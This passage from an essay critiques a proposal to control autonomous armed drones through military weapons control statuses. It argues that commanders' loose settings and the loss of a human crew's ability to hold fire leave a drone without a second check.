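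He anticipates the objection that commanders will choose settings that are too loose. He answers that it applies equally to human batteries, because the same commanders already set the same statuses for them, and people die when those are wrong. That is a fair reply to anyone who trusts commanders with human batteries but not with drones. It is less reassuring given that Hegseth has promised to do away with "stupid rules of engagement", since the secretary's attitude will influence the settings his officers choose. He also overlooks the check that a human crew provides. Under weapons free, a crew that recognises an airliner must still hold fire, so at least one other person can stop a careless setting from killing anybody. A drone under the same setting has a second check only if its designers gave it one.

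Thibeau borrows from fire control, the part of military practice that regulates when a weapon may shoot. A weapons control status sets how certain a crew must be about what a target is. It doesn't cover why the commander wants the target destroyed or whether he still does. Weapons tight might keep the drone over the far bank from attacking a tractor, but the ammunition vehicle on the bridge would still be a valid target.
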